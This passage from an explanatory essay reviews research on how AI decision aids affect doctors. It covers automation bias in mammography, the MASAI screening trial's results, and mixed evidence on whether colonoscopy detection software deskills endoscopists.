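Local explanations improved the average result because the AI was usually right. By these figures, they would improve it for any AI that was right more than a quarter of the time. They did not help physicians catch errors. When the AI was wrong, about three quarters of the physicians' answers were wrong too, whichever type of explanation it gave. Prinster and colleagues also found that the type of explanation influenced physicians without their noticing, so asking users which display they find convincing would not reveal the effect.

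The box on the X-ray looks much like the box in a colonoscopy, but it supports a diagnosis instead of pointing out something to inspect. A physician may see something in the marked region and still not know whether the AI has identified it correctly. A box's usefulness seems to depend on whether the AI is only detecting something or also identifying it.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to rely on the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

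| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. Diagnostic Imaging notes that nobody read the mammograms without AI. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the others, so the experiment cannot show how much of the fall in accuracy came from the suggestions.

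A later experiment tracked radiologists' eye movements. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they recognised, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

A doctor can check a box that the AI draws on an image by looking at the marked area. Checking an all-clear is much harder, and can be nearly impossible, because the doctor has to search the whole image, which was the original task. A colonoscopist who sees no box has the same problem, as does a driver whose display shows an empty road.

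### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence from clinical use comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In MASAI, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which was used to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

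Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to mammography screening with or without AI support. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

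| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the difference in interval cancers was not, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that the software would not raise the number of interval cancers by 20% or more. The trial does not establish that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses, although ecancer reports that it reduces them by 12%.

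An earlier analysis of the trial, which ecancer mentions, also found a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload. This saving came from dividing the work, which required the software to rank mammograms by risk but not to explain the ranking.

The higher sensitivity is harder to explain, because replacing two readers with one cannot by itself reveal more cancers. The marks may have drawn attention to things the radiologists would have overlooked. Radiologists may also have read more carefully when they knew that a mammogram had a high score, much as volunteers in the wildlife experiment did better when they knew the AI had deferred. The trial can't separate these effects because no group received the scores without the marks.

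Ease of checking cannot fully explain the MASAI results. A radiologist who looks at a marked spot often cannot tell whether it is cancer without further tests, yet the screening detected more cancers. Marking where to look may help even when looking is not enough for a diagnosis, provided that a more reliable test follows.

This evidence that an AI can direct human attention to the right cases is encouraging for Schöning and Westerkamp's proposal. But it comes from a screening programme where trained professionals had time to arrange more tests, advantages that the owner of a household device lacks.

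### Losing the skill to check

All of this assumes the user's own ability stays the same. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors who regularly use detection software become worse at working without it. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021, and it then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 unaided ones from the three months after.

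The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study compared two periods, though, and the centres' workload also changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies under study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture. The study has no data on how long doctors spent searching. The fall was also largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, where some decline would be likely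 by chance.

With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, more than in unaided ones from the same period but less than the 28.4% they had achieved before they had the software. A general loss of skill could explain the drop, but so could a change in the patients or the pace of work, because either would lower both the aided and unaided rates. If the doctors did lose skill, trials that compare aided and unaided colonoscopies by the same doctors may overstate the software's benefit, as Budzyń and colleagues point out.

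In a letter about the result, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool takes over one part of the job, doctors may redirect their attention to other parts. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two of his co-authors replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis and that controlled trials should test it.

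A newer study did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the software. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
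|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The improvement with the software was statistically significant only for the inexperienced doctors. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the before-to-after change in odds ran from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, which excludes a loss as large as the Polish one.

Both studies may still be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss occurs while doctors alternate between aided and unaided work and disappears after they stop using the software. Their study also counted only larger polyps, whereas the doctors in Poland may mainly have missed small ones, since the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed there. In Norway, the inexperienced doctors had also gained more than a year of practice by the last phase, which could have masked a loss.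 Pedersen and colleagues report that Okumura and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a three-year study at one centre, found no decline in unaided detection, but practice could have masked a loss there too.

The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is therefore weak, but a loss would be easy to miss. In the earlier example, the doctor found 80 of 100 adenomas alone and 98 with the software. If the number the doctor found alone fell by a fifth, to 64, the software would box about 32 of the 36 that the doctor now missed, and together they would still find about 96. A hospital that measured only aided colonoscopies would see a fall of about two points instead of 16. The loss would show when the software failed, and on the ten adenomas that the software did not box, of which the doctor would now find about six instead of eight.

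Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off. Practising this way on real patients denies them the software's help, but simulations would avoid this. A device that asks its user only about rare, difficult cases also gives the user little practice on the ordinary cases from which people usually learn. The low workload that Schöning and Westerkamp count as an advantage could therefore make the user's answers less reliable over time.
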